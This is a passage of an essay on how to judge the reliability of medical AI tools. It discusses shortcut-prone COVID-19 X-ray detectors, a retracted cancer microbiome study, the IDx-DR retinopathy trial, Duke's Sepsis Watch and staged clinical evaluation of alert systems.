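| Function | Fit between outputs and the field's knowledge | Negative | – |
| Function | Ability of the outputs to serve the purpose | Negative | – |

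The choice of metric can change how well a program appears to perform. Suppose a program searches 10,000 entries in patients' records for the 20 that mention a rare disease. It finds 18 of them and wrongly returns 22 others. Fewer than half of the entries it returns are relevant, yet its specificity is 99.8 per cent. Ratti and Zuchowski therefore suggest judging such a program by precision and recall (also called positive predictive value and sensitivity). For a diagnostic program, where correctly clearing healthy people also matters, they suggest sensitivity and specificity.

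Subgroup results can reveal failures that an average hides. Ratti and Zuchowski cite a 2021 study in which Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that models built on three radiology datasets performed poorly for underserved patient groups.

The functional dimension distinguishes what a tool does (its effect function) from what it is used to achieve (its purpose function). An electric screwdriver's effect function is to turn screws, and its purpose function might be to hang a painting. A machine learning system can classify or predict well without serving its purpose, as the pneumonia model did. Similarly, researchers who use AI to study poverty treat measuring it as a prediction problem, which may introduce assumptions that people who measure poverty would not accept.

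### Detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays

In 2020, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and found that they relied heavily on medically irrelevant differences between collections of images. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) gives fuller results.

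The problem started with how developers obtained their images. In a dataset that DeGrave and colleagues built to match the published ones, all 408 X-rays showing COVID-19 came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while all 112,120 X-rays without it came from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the style of lettering on the images, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

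The network's area under the curve was 0.992 on held-out images from the same collections, but 0.76 on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Guessing would score 0.5, so the network lost about half of its advantage over chance. A network trained on the Spanish images fell even further, from 0.995 to 0.70, when tested on the first dataset. Nine other network designs also did worse on images from a source they weren't trained on.

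The researchers then looked for the clues the networks were using. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the corners of the images and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. To test whether the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The predicted probability of COVID-19 for the patient without it rose from about one in a million to about 50 per cent. Cropping the images to remove the letters did not improve results at new hospitals, probably because the networks had many other clues.

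Better data did help. The researchers assembled another dataset in which the images with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals over the same period. It was about a twentieth the size of the original Spanish dataset, but a network trained on it scored 0.80 on outside images, compared with 0.70 for one trained on the original.

Data provenance is the component of the learning ensemble that would most likely have caught this error. Anyone who listed the source of each group of images could have noticed that source and diagnosis coincided. But many developers named their sources in their papers and still did not recognise the problem. DeGrave and his co-authors used those published details to reconstruct a typical dataset.

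The framework's advice about provenance could even have been misleading. Ratti and Zuchowski suggest that more diverse sources might have reduced the risk of shortcuts, but the COVID-19 images in the faulty dataset already came from many countries and hospitals, while the best dataset came from a single region. It was more important for each source to include patients both with and without the disease. DeGrave and Janizek recommend this in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, and add that clinicians should help identify possible confounders.

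Explanation tools, another component, could have revealed the shortcuts, but only if developers had used them thoroughly. Several groups had published saliency maps of their COVID-19 detectors, but DeGrave found that each group showed maps for only one to three images and reported no shortcuts. These groups would have passed a checklist that asked only whether developers had used explanation tools.

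### Detecting cancer from microbial DNA

The other failure is a set of classifiers that appeared to recognise cancers by the microbes in them. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) searched for microbial DNA in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large collection of genetic data from tumours and normal tissue. Most of their classifiers were 95 to 100 per cent accurate. The team also used microbial DNA in blood plasma to tell 100 cancer patients' samples from those of 69 healthy people. By the time *Nature* retracted the study in June 2024, it had 610 citations and had been key to forming a biotech company, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024).

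In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) showed that most of the microbes Poore and colleagues had reported were not in the samples. Sequencing produces millions of short stretches of DNA called reads. Poore and colleagues took the reads that had not matched a human reference genome and compared them with a database of microbial genomes. But many human reads fail to match the reference, and many of the microbial genomes in the database contained pieces of human DNA by mistake. The leftover human reads matched these pieces, so the software counted them as microbial. For example, Poore and colleagues reported an average of 560,000 reads of *Streptococcus* in each bladder cancer sample, while Gihawi and colleagues found 36.

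Gihawi and colleagues also found an error in how the team had normalised the counts to remove differences between batches of samples. The normalisation had accidentally given the samples values that revealed the type of cancer. None of the 79 samples of one adrenal cancer contained any reads of *Hepandensovirus*, but after normalisation 71 of them had the value 3.078874655. Very few other samples had a value that low. A classifier could therefore identify this cancer from a virus that had not been detected in any of its samples.

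To see how much difference this made, Gihawi and colleagues selected samples and microbes for which every original count was zero, so the table contained no information. They then trained classifiers on the normalised values of those counts. The classifiers had a median sensitivity of 94 per cent and a median specificity of 90 per cent.

Poore's group defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* before agreeing to the retraction. The argument about normalisation continues in *Reply to Austin and Korem*, where Salzberg (2025) responds to two researchers who argue that normalisation can reasonably produce values associated with a disease. But the inflated counts alone would have been enough to invalidate Poore's study. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, in *Retraction Note*, withdrew a study that had used the same data after failing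 to reproduce its results. In a later analysis of 5,734 samples, described in ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study, scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome*, Salzberg's team again found far fewer microbial reads, though they did find some microbes with well-established links to cancer, such as *Helicobacter pylori*, which causes stomach cancer.

Ratti and Zuchowski name two components that could have signaled a problem. One is data specification, because researchers already knew that databases of microbial genomes contained human DNA. The other is how well the outputs fit the field's knowledge, because some of the microbes had never been found in humans before and *Hepandensovirus* infects shrimp.

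Both would have been useful warnings, but neither would have been conclusive. Poore and colleagues knew that contamination was a risk, and in their strictest analysis they discarded up to 92.3 per cent of the data to remove it. A reviewer looking for evidence that they had avoided this known failure would have found plenty. Gihawi and colleagues say that the strange microbes alone were not a fatal flaw. They were a reason to look more closely, and the re-analysis exposed the errors.

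Ratti and Zuchowski do not discuss the normalisation error, and it is hard to see which component would have caught it. A detailed description of the data processing might have made an expert suspicious. But the classifiers would have passed the usual test on held-out samples, because normalisation had given those samples the same telltale values. Training classifiers on a table of zeros exposed the error, because they did better than chance when they should not have. The framework does not require such a test, so somebody would have to think of it and run it.

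### Computational reliabilism

Ratti and Zuchowski describe their framework as a form of reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it. A process is reliable if it yields a high proportion of true beliefs. For example, someone who reads a good thermometer can be justified in believing that it is 20 degrees outside without knowing how thermometers work.

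Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended this idea to computers in 2018 under the name computational reliabilism, and Durán has developed it since. On this view, people can justifiably rely on an opaque algorithm if certain "reliability indicators" support it. One indicator is technical performance, including how developers validated the algorithm. Another is whether the algorithm fits established knowledge. Durán's example of an algorithm that fails this second test is software purported to detect criminality from faces, which uses categories that have no basis in research on crime.

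Ratti and Zuchowski's account has a lot in common with Durán's, and they regard the two as compatible. They list three differences. Durán's account also covers computer simulations and older kinds of AI, while theirs is specific to machine learning. They explain in more detail how each component supports reliability. They also distinguish between ensemble-reliability and use-reliability, which Durán does not do as far as they know. This distinction is probably the most valuable of the three differences, since the COVID-19 detectors passed the usual validation tests in their original setting and then did much worse elsewhere.

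The 2026 definition is slightly at odds with reliabilism. Traditional reliabilism requires a process to be reliable, but does not require anyone to be able to show that it is. Ratti and Zuchowski now define a learning ensemble by the reasons it gives people to believe that a system is reliable. This makes sense for a hospital, which cannot act on reliability it has no evidence for, but it turns the framework into an account of evidence. They do say they use "reliable" more broadly than philosophers usually do.

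They also say that transparency is redundant, because a learning ensemble can manage the risks of opacity without removing it. DeGrave and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite from the X-ray study, that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. The two positions differ less in practice, since Ratti and Zuchowski include explanation tools among their components. But "redundant" still seems too strong, because the drop in accuracy at new hospitals showed only that something was wrong. Finding out what the networks were relying on required explanation tools and experiments based on what those tools revealed.

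### What the comparison with medicine added

Most of the components come from the reporting guidelines. Ratti and Zuchowski add explanation tools, which they say are missing from the guidelines, and give more weight to the uncertainty of each output. They take the distinction between effect and purpose from philosophers of technology. A developer who had read the same works could have written a very similar list without thinking about drugs. The three dimensions also differ from those of an intervention ensemble, which concern the treatment, the population and the outcome.

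Ratti and Zuchowski could reply that they never intended a close match. They could also point out that SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI grew out of guidelines for clinical trials, so the list already draws partly on medicine. That is true, but it means that medical researchers had carried over much of the content by 2020. The philosophical comparison mainly adds a way to organise the items, according to whether each supports reliability in the original setting, in a new one, or in both. This is helpful, but it doesn't yet give developers a new procedure.

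The list also omits the part of clinical translation that London stressed most. Two of the three guidelines exist to improve trials, but no component in the table is a trial result. Every mechanism under function is negative, so the framework can help a hospital reject a tool that is unfit for its purpose but gives little help in showing that a tool achieves its purpose. For a drug, a confirmatory trial provides that evidence. When Ratti and Zuchowski introduce the functional dimension, they mention evidence that the intended uses are achievable, and they present their components only as examples, so they could easily add trial results. By building their ensemble around patient care, McCradden and colleagues give more attention to whether a tool achieves its purpose.

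### Finding the boundaries

Kimmelman's account of drugs includes a step-by-step search for boundaries, but Ratti and Zuchowski give developers no comparable procedure. Developers can report that all their training images came from adults, but that shows only the limits of the data. The model may still work for children, or fail for some adults.

Suppose a hospital needs a diagnostic model with a sensitivity of at least 90 per cent. The developers test a model trained on adults and find that its sensitivity is 94 per cent in adults, 92 per cent in teenagers and 71 per cent in younger children. The model therefore meets the hospital's standard only for patients aged about 13 or older. To find this boundary, the developers had to test the model on patients unlike those in the training data, and someone had to decide that 90 per cent was good enough. The framework does not set such thresholds.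 Ratti and Zuchowski say only that the standard should depend on the purpose, and should be much stricter if the software's diagnosis overrides all other reasoning.

The lack of thresholds is easier to excuse than the lack of a search procedure, because a single set of thresholds for every system would make little sense. Ratti and Zuchowski acknowledge that much more needs to be said about how to build and evaluate learning ensembles. They also quote Grote and two co-authors, who write that building a reliable system usually takes trial and error.

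Researchers have developed search procedures for some specific faults. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each trained to detect one possible shortcut in a set of chest X-rays, such as image sharpness or contrast. If a network can tell the COVID-19 images from the others by that feature, the dataset contains the shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Developers could add such a test to a learning ensemble, although it finds only the shortcuts someone has thought to look for.

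### Judging whether a new setting is similar

Use-reliability depends on whether the new setting is similar to the old one in the ways that matter, and even experts can misjudge this. DeGrave and colleagues expected the Spanish dataset to contain fewer shortcuts, because all its images came from one region and the same research team had published them. The network trained on it still did badly elsewhere. The COVID-19-negative images came from a single hospital, while the positive ones came from several hospitals and a different period, and these differences apparently mattered more than the shared region.

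Ratti and Zuchowski say that doctors prescribing a drug must judge whether the patient is similar enough to those in the ensemble. They could say that hospitals must make the same kind of judgement about software. The documentation would help, because a hospital that knows a model was trained on images processed by one manufacturer's software can check whether its own images were processed the same way. But the documentation covers only the differences that its writers thought worth recording, and an opaque model may be sensitive to others.

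Good results in the new setting only partly solve the problem. In both datasets that DeGrave and colleagues first compared, a higher proportion of men than women had COVID-19, and networks of the same design could tell a patient's sex from an X-ray almost perfectly. A detector that used sex as a clue would keep some of its accuracy at a new hospital and appear to have use-reliability there. It would lose that accuracy if the disease became equally common in men and women.

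## The AI tool as one part of patient care

Ratti and Zuchowski describe the learning ensemble as "implicitly London's proposal", but London had already co-authored an explicit proposal that is quite different. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) treats the model as the counterpart of the drug itself, so the intervention ensemble is the model plus everything that must surround it in care. London and David Danks had applied the same idea to self-driving cars in 2018.

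McCradden and her co-authors think most guidance on medical AI focuses too narrowly on producing a good model. They want developers to describe everything that has to be in place for a model to help patients, and then gather evidence that the whole arrangement does more good than the alternatives. They drew on regulations, reporting guidelines and their experience introducing models into hospitals, and arrived at six elements.

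The main example is IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore. The program checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, known as diabetic retinopathy. In 2018 it became the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image.

| Element | What it covers | IDx-DR |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | Whom the tool should help, and how | Finding more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes at ordinary clinics, so that specialists can treat it early |
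| Task and outcome | What the tool does, and what staff do with its output | Referral to an eye specialist after a positive result, another scan later after a negative one |
| Performance thresholds | How well the tool must do, compared with the alternatives | Sensitivity above 75 per cent and specificity above 77.5 per cent |
| Performance across subpopulations | Whether it works for everyone whose care it affects | Accuracy by sex, race, ethnicity and age |
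| Use parameters and limits | The conditions in which it works or fails | A standard camera, operators with four hours' training, patients with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy |
| Monitoring | How staff would notice if it got worse | No published plan that McCradden and her co-authors could find |

### The trial of IDx-DR

More than 24,000 people in the United States lose some of their vision to diabetic retinopathy each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. IDx-DR is intended to bring the examination to the clinic they already visit.

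Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the program at ten primary care sites between January and July 2017. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. At each site, staff who had never photographed an eye took a four-hour course and then photographed the participants' retinas. The program flagged pictures that were too poor to use. After three failed attempts, the staff widened the participant's pupils with drops and tried again.

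A certified photographer then took a second set of pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without knowing the program's answer, and their majority verdict served as the reference. The program's developer, IDx, paid for the trial. To limit IDx's influence, an outside company locked the software before the trial started and kept the developer away from the results until the data were final.

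The researchers could fully analyse 819 participants.

| | More than mild disease | Mild or no disease |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result from IDx-DR | 173 | 65 |
| Negative result from IDx-DR | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

The program therefore had a sensitivity of 87.4 per cent (173 of 198) and a specificity of 89.5 per cent (556 of 621). The published headline figures, 87.2 and 90.7 per cent, come from a statistical model, which adjusts the specificity because the researchers recruited extra high-risk patients partway through.

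Both figures clearly exceed the minimum values in the first table. Abràmoff and his co-authors also report that the program exceeded higher goals of 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity. The sensitivity result is less certain, because its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent and so includes values below the goal. They compare the program's sensitivity with earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected between 33 and 73 per cent of cases, but those studies involved other patients. Nobody in the trial compared the program with an ophthalmologist examining the same people.

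An almost identical version of the program had reached a sensitivity of 97 per cent on stored images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the more thorough reference standard and partly to the photographs being taken by beginners. The review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* describes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR's sensitivity ranged from 79 to 91 per cent, depending on which grading standard was used as the reference.

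Most of the 25 missed cases were not among the most urgent. IDx-DR identified 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

The evidence on subpopulations is thinner. The analysis found no significant differences by sex, race or ethnicity, and slightly higher specificity in people over 65. McCradden and colleagues describe the results for sex, race and ethnicity as equivalent, which is too strong because a trial can easily miss a real difference in a small group. Only 12 of the 819 participants were Asian, for example. They themselves mention BoneXpert, a program that estimates the age of children's bones and performs well overall, but had a higher error rate among girls in India in one study.

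Nearly a quarter of patients in the trial needed the eye drops. Among the 852 people with a completed expert grading, the program never got usable pictures of 33, and 10 of those 33 had the disease. A clinic needs a plan for such patients. It also needs to explain to patients that a negative result does not mean their eyes are healthy. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them got a negative result. IDx-DR was not designed to detect glaucoma, but a patient with glaucoma who skips an ordinary eye examination because of a negative result may go undiagnosed.

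Even the interval before the next scan is unsettled. McCradden and her co-authors give it as six months in one place and 12 months in another. Professional guidance supports yearly checks for people with mild disease or no disease, but the trial did not test any interval.

Monitoring is the weakest element. IDx-DR was a locked algorithm, so it did not change as it processed new patients, but the pictures may still change if a clinic buys a new camera or hires staff who take worse ones. The clinic would struggle to notice if the program began missing more cases, because people with negative results do not normally see a specialist. In the trial, 25 of the 581 people with negative results, or about 4 per cent, had the disease. An expert who rechecked 100 negative results would expect to find only about four missed cases, too few to distinguish a moderate rise from chance, so useful monitoring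 would require rechecking many more.

### From a correct result to better sight

The trial established that IDx-DR usually agrees with experts when newly trained staff take the pictures, but not that using it helps anyone keep their sight. Every participant had both sets of photographs, so there was no group without the program for comparison, and the researchers did not measure later vision.

It is reasonable to hope that patients benefit, since regular eye examinations have substantially reduced blindness. But accurate detection has not always helped patients as expected. McCradden and her co-authors cite computer-aided cancer screening, which reliably finds abnormalities, many of them harmless, and can lead to anxiety and unnecessary tests.

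As in the earlier screening-clinic example, the positive predictive value falls as the disease becomes rarer. If p is the proportion of the people screened who have it, the formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

In the trial, 24 per cent of participants had the disease, and 173 of the 238 positive results (73 per cent) were correct. But this group included the extra high-risk patients. Without them, 97 of 500 participants (19.4 per cent) had the disease. At that rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 67 per cent of positive results would be correct. If only 5 per cent of patients had the disease, as might happen in a clinic that had already found most existing cases, about 31 per cent of positive results would be correct, and more than two in three referrals would be unnecessary.

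A correct referral helps only if the patient sees a specialist. According to *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, patients may not go because of the cost, the logistics or the lack of a specialist nearby. The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* adds that physicians sometimes fail to refer them. IDx-DR can remove these obstacles to the first examination, but they may still keep patients from seeing a specialist afterward.

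Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 194 have the disease, and half of those referred see a specialist. IDx-DR flags about 170 of the 194, and 85 of them see a specialist. So 109 people with the disease, more than half, get no help from the program. Some of the 85 would have seen a specialist anyway, and the rest still need effective treatment.

If the clinic had a program with the 97 per cent sensitivity achieved in the laboratory, about 94 people with the disease would see a specialist, a gain of 9. If it instead kept IDx-DR and persuaded three-quarters of referred patients to go, about 127 people with the disease would see one, a gain of 42. In this example, having someone phone patients and book their appointments could do more good than a much better algorithm.

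*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial in which an autonomous AI system raised screening completion among young people with diabetes to 100 per cent. The completion rate is closer to a benefit than accuracy is, but it doesn't measure sight.

### Why other tools are harder to fit into care

Reading a retinal photograph is an unusually self-contained task. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) argue that AI's success at such tasks is a poor guide to the rest of medicine, because the program can often ignore the wider context. They consider sepsis, in which the body damages itself in reacting to an infection, more typical. Doctors often disagree about who has it.

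Sokol and his co-authors describe two ways in which a sepsis model can perform well on stored data and be useless on a ward. The first is to rely on information from the future. Hospital records may list a blood test result under the time a nurse took the sample, although the result arrived much later. A model trained on such records can seem to predict sepsis early by using results that no doctor would have had yet.

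The second is to ignore whether a patient is getting better or worse. Suppose one patient is recovering and another is getting worse, but their measurements match at noon. A model that uses only those measurements must give both the same score, although one may be ready to go home and the other may soon need intensive care.

Sokol and colleagues recommend building tools that help doctors reason rather than tools that give them a conclusion. They think a modest tool that doctors use can do more good than a powerful one they ignore. This is plausible, but in their paper they argue for it without testing such tools.

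### The nurses who made Sepsis Watch work

Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, shows how much of an ensemble can consist of people's work. According to *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), emergency department clinicians felt that most failures in treating sepsis came from poor follow-up rather than missed diagnoses. Staff had to complete dozens of steps within six hours of detecting sepsis. The developers therefore devoted most of the software's functions to monitoring patients and tracking treatment.

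The model calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every hour, and a nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watches the scores on a tablet. If a score rises above 60 per cent, the nurse phones the physician in charge, who decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis. At this threshold the positive predictive value was 20 per cent, so about one in five of the nurse's calls would be correct.

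That would be a poor result for a program that diagnosed patients by itself, but it may be acceptable if a nurse handles the alerts. The hospital had previously tried an automatic pop-up warning. It appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86 per cent of the warnings.

McCradden and colleagues write that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish showed that the efficacy of Sepsis Watch depended heavily on nurses. The study they cite, *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018), covers the period before the launch. It describes a team worried about alarm fatigue and unsure how to win the trust of doctors and nurses. Managers wanted statistics, while front-line staff found individual cases more convincing.

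Later accounts give better evidence about the nurses. Sendak and colleagues, a group that included Elish and the system's developers, report that nurses began, without anyone having planned it, to read a patient's full record before phoning so they could answer the physician's questions. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins call such efforts "repair work" and say that hospitals often overlook and undervalue it. Nurses had to tell doctors about risks without seeming to overstep the professional hierarchy. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that they used what they knew about the team's schedules and judged physicians' moods by asking how they were doing.

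A nurse who had read the record could also explain why a patient looked ill, whereas the model's scores came without reasons. Sendak and his co-authors conclude that a model's outputs need not be explainable, but that clinical decisions still require justification, and that turning outputs into justified decisions takes considerable work. This partly answers Holm's worry about validated black boxes, because the reasons for a decision can come from another part of the ensemble.

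It is unclear how much difference the nurses made to patients. The accounts come from a single hospital, and several authors had built the system. The trial registration, copied in BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, defines the intervention as the model, the dashboard and the rapid response team together. Testing them together is right if the ensemble is what helps patients, but it cannot show what the model would have achieved with fewer nurses, or the nurses without the model. The main outcome, according to trials.co, was how often staff completed the recommended treatment steps, which is a surrogate for survival.

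Researchers in San Diego did measure deaths in their study of a different sepsis model, which sends its alerts to nurses. Physician's Weekly reports that after the model was introduced, in-hospital deaths among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points and completion of the treatment steps rose by 5 points. The study covered January 2021 to April 2023 and compared patients before and after the change. The model may not account for all of the improvement, because the COVID-19 pandemic also altered hospital care in those years.

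### How the two ensembles differ

A learning ensemble describes how developers built a model and where there is reason to trust it, while the ensemble that McCradden and her co-authors propose describes a practice that should benefit patients. The two partly overlap, since both include the tool's purpose, its results for subgroups and the conditions for using it. But Ratti and Zuchowski do not cite the 2023 paper or discuss how their framework relates to it.

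The 2023 framework is weaker on how the model was developed. None of its six elements explicitly covers the source of the training data, so a hospital could complete all six without discovering that a model relied on a shortcut, as the COVID-19 detectors did.

Knowing how a model was built can also fill gaps in a trial's evidence. The developers of IDx-DR trained separate detectors for most of the kinds of damage that doctors look for, such as small haemorrhages, and they argue that these signs look the same in people of every race. This is some reason to expect the program to work for Asian patients, although the trial included very few. The argument is theoretical and could be wrong, but without it a clinic would have almost no basis for predicting how well the program would work for these patients.

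The learning ensemble is weaker on what happens after the model produces an output. It specifies who should use the tool, but not how much work the tool will create for them. It also leaves out trial results and has no component for monitoring the model in use. A complete learning ensemble for Sepsis Watch could include the positive predictive value of 20 per cent but omit the need for someone to make the calls.

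McCradden and her co-authors allow such work to be included under the task and the conditions of use, but they do not make it a separate element. When they describe IDx-DR, they include the operators' training but do not assign anyone to check that referred patients see a specialist, and they do not mention what the staff would cost. They acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether their framework improves decisions about AI tools.

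The two ensembles can be combined, with the learning ensemble serving as the record of one component of care. Developers can best compile that record, while a hospital has to work out the rest with its own staff. The parts still have to be tested together, because a change to the model can disrupt the clinical practice around it. Suppose a new version of Sepsis Watch caught more cases but had a positive predictive value of only 10 per cent. Nurses would make ten calls for each correct one instead of five, and physicians might start to ignore the calls, which could make care worse even though the model was more sensitive.

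A combined ensemble would also be harder to pass on than a drug and its label. The Duke team wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet for Sepsis Watch, based partly on drug labels. It includes the model's area under the curve, a warning against using it in intensive care without further evaluation, and an instruction for hospitals to test it on their own patients first. It also records that the company Cohere Med licensed the model in July 2019. A hospital that obtained the model this way would still have to find its own nurses, who would have to work out for themselves how to get its physicians to listen.

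## The stages of clinical testing applied to AI deployment

A hospital that obtains another hospital's model can build its own ensemble in steps, and it can take the early steps without exposing patients to the model's mistakes. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) compares five stages of testing for medical AI with the phases of drug testing. The first two columns of the table below follow that comparison.

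| Stage for AI | Nearest stage for a drug | Who bears the risk | Result that should stop the project or send it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective testing | Laboratory and animal studies | Almost nobody, apart from some loss of privacy | Accuracy collapses on data from other hospitals |
| Silent trial | None | Almost nobody, since no one acts on the output | Accuracy falls on live data, or the output comes too late |
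| Small live study | Phases 1 and 2 | A few patients and the staff who use the tool | Patients come to harm, or staff find no workable way to use it |
| Confirmatory trial | Phase 3 | Patients with and without the tool | Patients do no better than under ordinary care |
| Monitoring after adoption | Monitoring after approval | Everyone whose care the tool affects | Accuracy drops, new harms appear or staff stop responding |

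### From stored cases to ordinary care

Retrospective testing on stored cases shows whether a model can find the relevant pattern at all. Like laboratory work on drugs, it is an inexpensive way to discard bad candidates, with the advantage that the records come from people rather than mice. It is also easy to do badly. In his 2022 article, London cites a registry of cardiovascular prediction models in which 58 per cent had never been externally validated. He also describes collections of COVID-19 images that people expanded, renamed and recirculated, so that developers might test a model on images it had already trained on.

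In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases, but clinicians do not see its outputs. Developers learn whether the data arrive in time and whether the model remains accurate outside a curated dataset. Drug testing has no such stage, because researchers cannot test a drug in patients without exposing them to its effects.

The hospital needs to decide beforehand what to do if someone running the trial sees an alert about a patient in danger. Warning the doctors would mean the trial was no longer silent for that patient, but saying nothing could allow a preventable death. The researchers could avoid the dilemma by looking at outputs only after patients have gone home, though they would then find faults more slowly. A silent trial also can't show what staff would do with the output. Since every patient in it receives the usual care, a silent trial would not have exposed the pneumonia model's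 mistake about asthma.

The small live study is the first stage in which the software affects treatment. Vasey and colleagues consulted 151 experts from 18 countries to write DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting these studies. It lists 27 items that researchers should report, including the software version, the training users received, how often and why users disagreed with the software, and how their performance changed with practice. The guideline treats users as study participants alongside patients, because an experienced nurse and a new one may get different results from the same program.

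Two of the experts' decisions fit the idea of exploration well. Vasey and colleagues make a comparison group optional, because small studies can rarely show whether a tool is effective. They also let researchers change the system during the study if they report when, why and with what result. But DECIDE-AI covers only what researchers report, so a badly designed study could comply with every item. The experts left out interpretability and users' trust, for which they found no accepted measures, and dropped two proposed items on cost.

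The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* advises researchers not to wait until a model's accuracy is established before recording how clinicians review, override or act on its recommendations.

A confirmatory trial then compares one fixed version of the whole arrangement with ordinary care. The match with drug testing is closest here, because both kinds of trial test whether an intervention changes patients' outcomes. Accurate prediction does not show that it does. London's example is tobacco-stained fingers, which may help to predict lung cancer, although cleaning them does not prevent the disease. In his notation, p(t | m) is the probability of an outcome t given a measurement m, and p(t | do(m)) is its probability if someone intervenes to bring m about. The two can differ greatly, and retrospective and silent tests estimate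 only p(t | m).

London suggests randomising clusters, such as whole wards, when researchers test changes in hospital practice. This suits an alert system, because a nurse who has learned from the alerts on some patients cannot set that knowledge aside when treating others. If the trial finds no benefit, the hospital should drop that ensemble. More exploration makes sense only if the earlier studies left out something specific that might plausibly have mattered. Otherwise the developers could keep proposing new settings forever.

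Monitoring can catch harms too rare for the trial to detect, as well as the effects of changes in the hospital. During the pandemic, for example, sepsis alerts rose at hospitals that used AI to detect the condition. Staff can switch off a faulty program within minutes, which is easier than recalling a drug, but someone first has to notice the fault.

### Exploring one alert system

Exploration for an AI tool means varying who gets the output, when, about which patients and with what response, as well as the threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose a hospital has 500 patients on its wards, of whom 20 deteriorate dangerously each day. A model scores all of them, and a response team visits anyone whose score crosses a threshold. A visit takes 20 minutes and the team has 800 minutes a day, so it can make 40 visits. A silent trial gives these daily averages:

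| Threshold | Alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Share of deteriorating patients flagged | True alerts the team can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | 8 | 50% | 40% | 8 |
| Medium | 40 | 14 | 35% | 70% | 14 |
| Low | 100 | 18 | 18% | 90% | About 7 |

At the low threshold, the model flags the most patients who need help, but the team reaches the fewest of them because it gets to only 40 of the 100 alerts and can't tell which are true. Taking the highest scores first would help, but alerts arrive throughout the day, so nurses can't compare the current ones with those that will come later.

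The best threshold also depends on staffing. If the team has half as much time at weekends, it can make 20 visits. It would then reach about 7 true alerts at the medium threshold and all 8 at the high one. A hospital that kept its weekday threshold at weekends would no longer be using the best one, even though the software had not changed.

The other dimensions matter just as much:

- **User.** The hospital could send the 100 low-threshold alerts to nurses on its 20 wards, or five per ward each day. If they acted on half, they would reach 9 of the 18 true alerts, fewer than the response team reaches at the medium threshold.
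- **Point in the workflow.** Suppose treatment works only if it starts within three hours of an alert, and doctors read the alerts on rounds 12 hours apart. Only about a quarter of the 14 true alerts at the medium threshold would be fresh enough.
- **Patient group.** Suppose patients recovering from surgery produce 15 of the 40 medium-threshold alerts but only one of the true ones. Leaving them out reduces the total to 25 alerts, 13 of them true, and saves the team five hours a day.
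- **Response protocol.** Phoning the ward might take 10 minutes instead of 20. At the low threshold, the team could then follow up about 14 true alerts, the same number as by visiting at the medium threshold, but a phone call may miss what a visit would reveal.

Three thresholds and two options on each of the other four dimensions give 48 combinations, but the hospital does not have to try all of them on patients. It can use the scores recorded in the silent trial to work out how many alerts each of the six combinations of threshold and patient group would produce. That leaves eight ways of organising the response, which the hospital can test only in live use. Drug developers have no equivalent shortcut, because they cannot learn what 40 mg would do from patients who took 20 mg.

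Suppose the live study finds that visits really take 30 minutes, so the team can make only 26 a day. The medium threshold still works, but only if the hospital leaves out surgical patients, which keeps alerts to 25 a day. That version can go into a confirmatory trial, and the hospital has a documented boundary to share with others. To find out how many alerts staff can handle before they start ignoring them, the hospital would have to have some nurses work shifts with too many. Those nurses and their patients would be in a similar position to volunteers who take too high a dose of a new drug, so the hospital should keep such shifts few and have extra staff ready.

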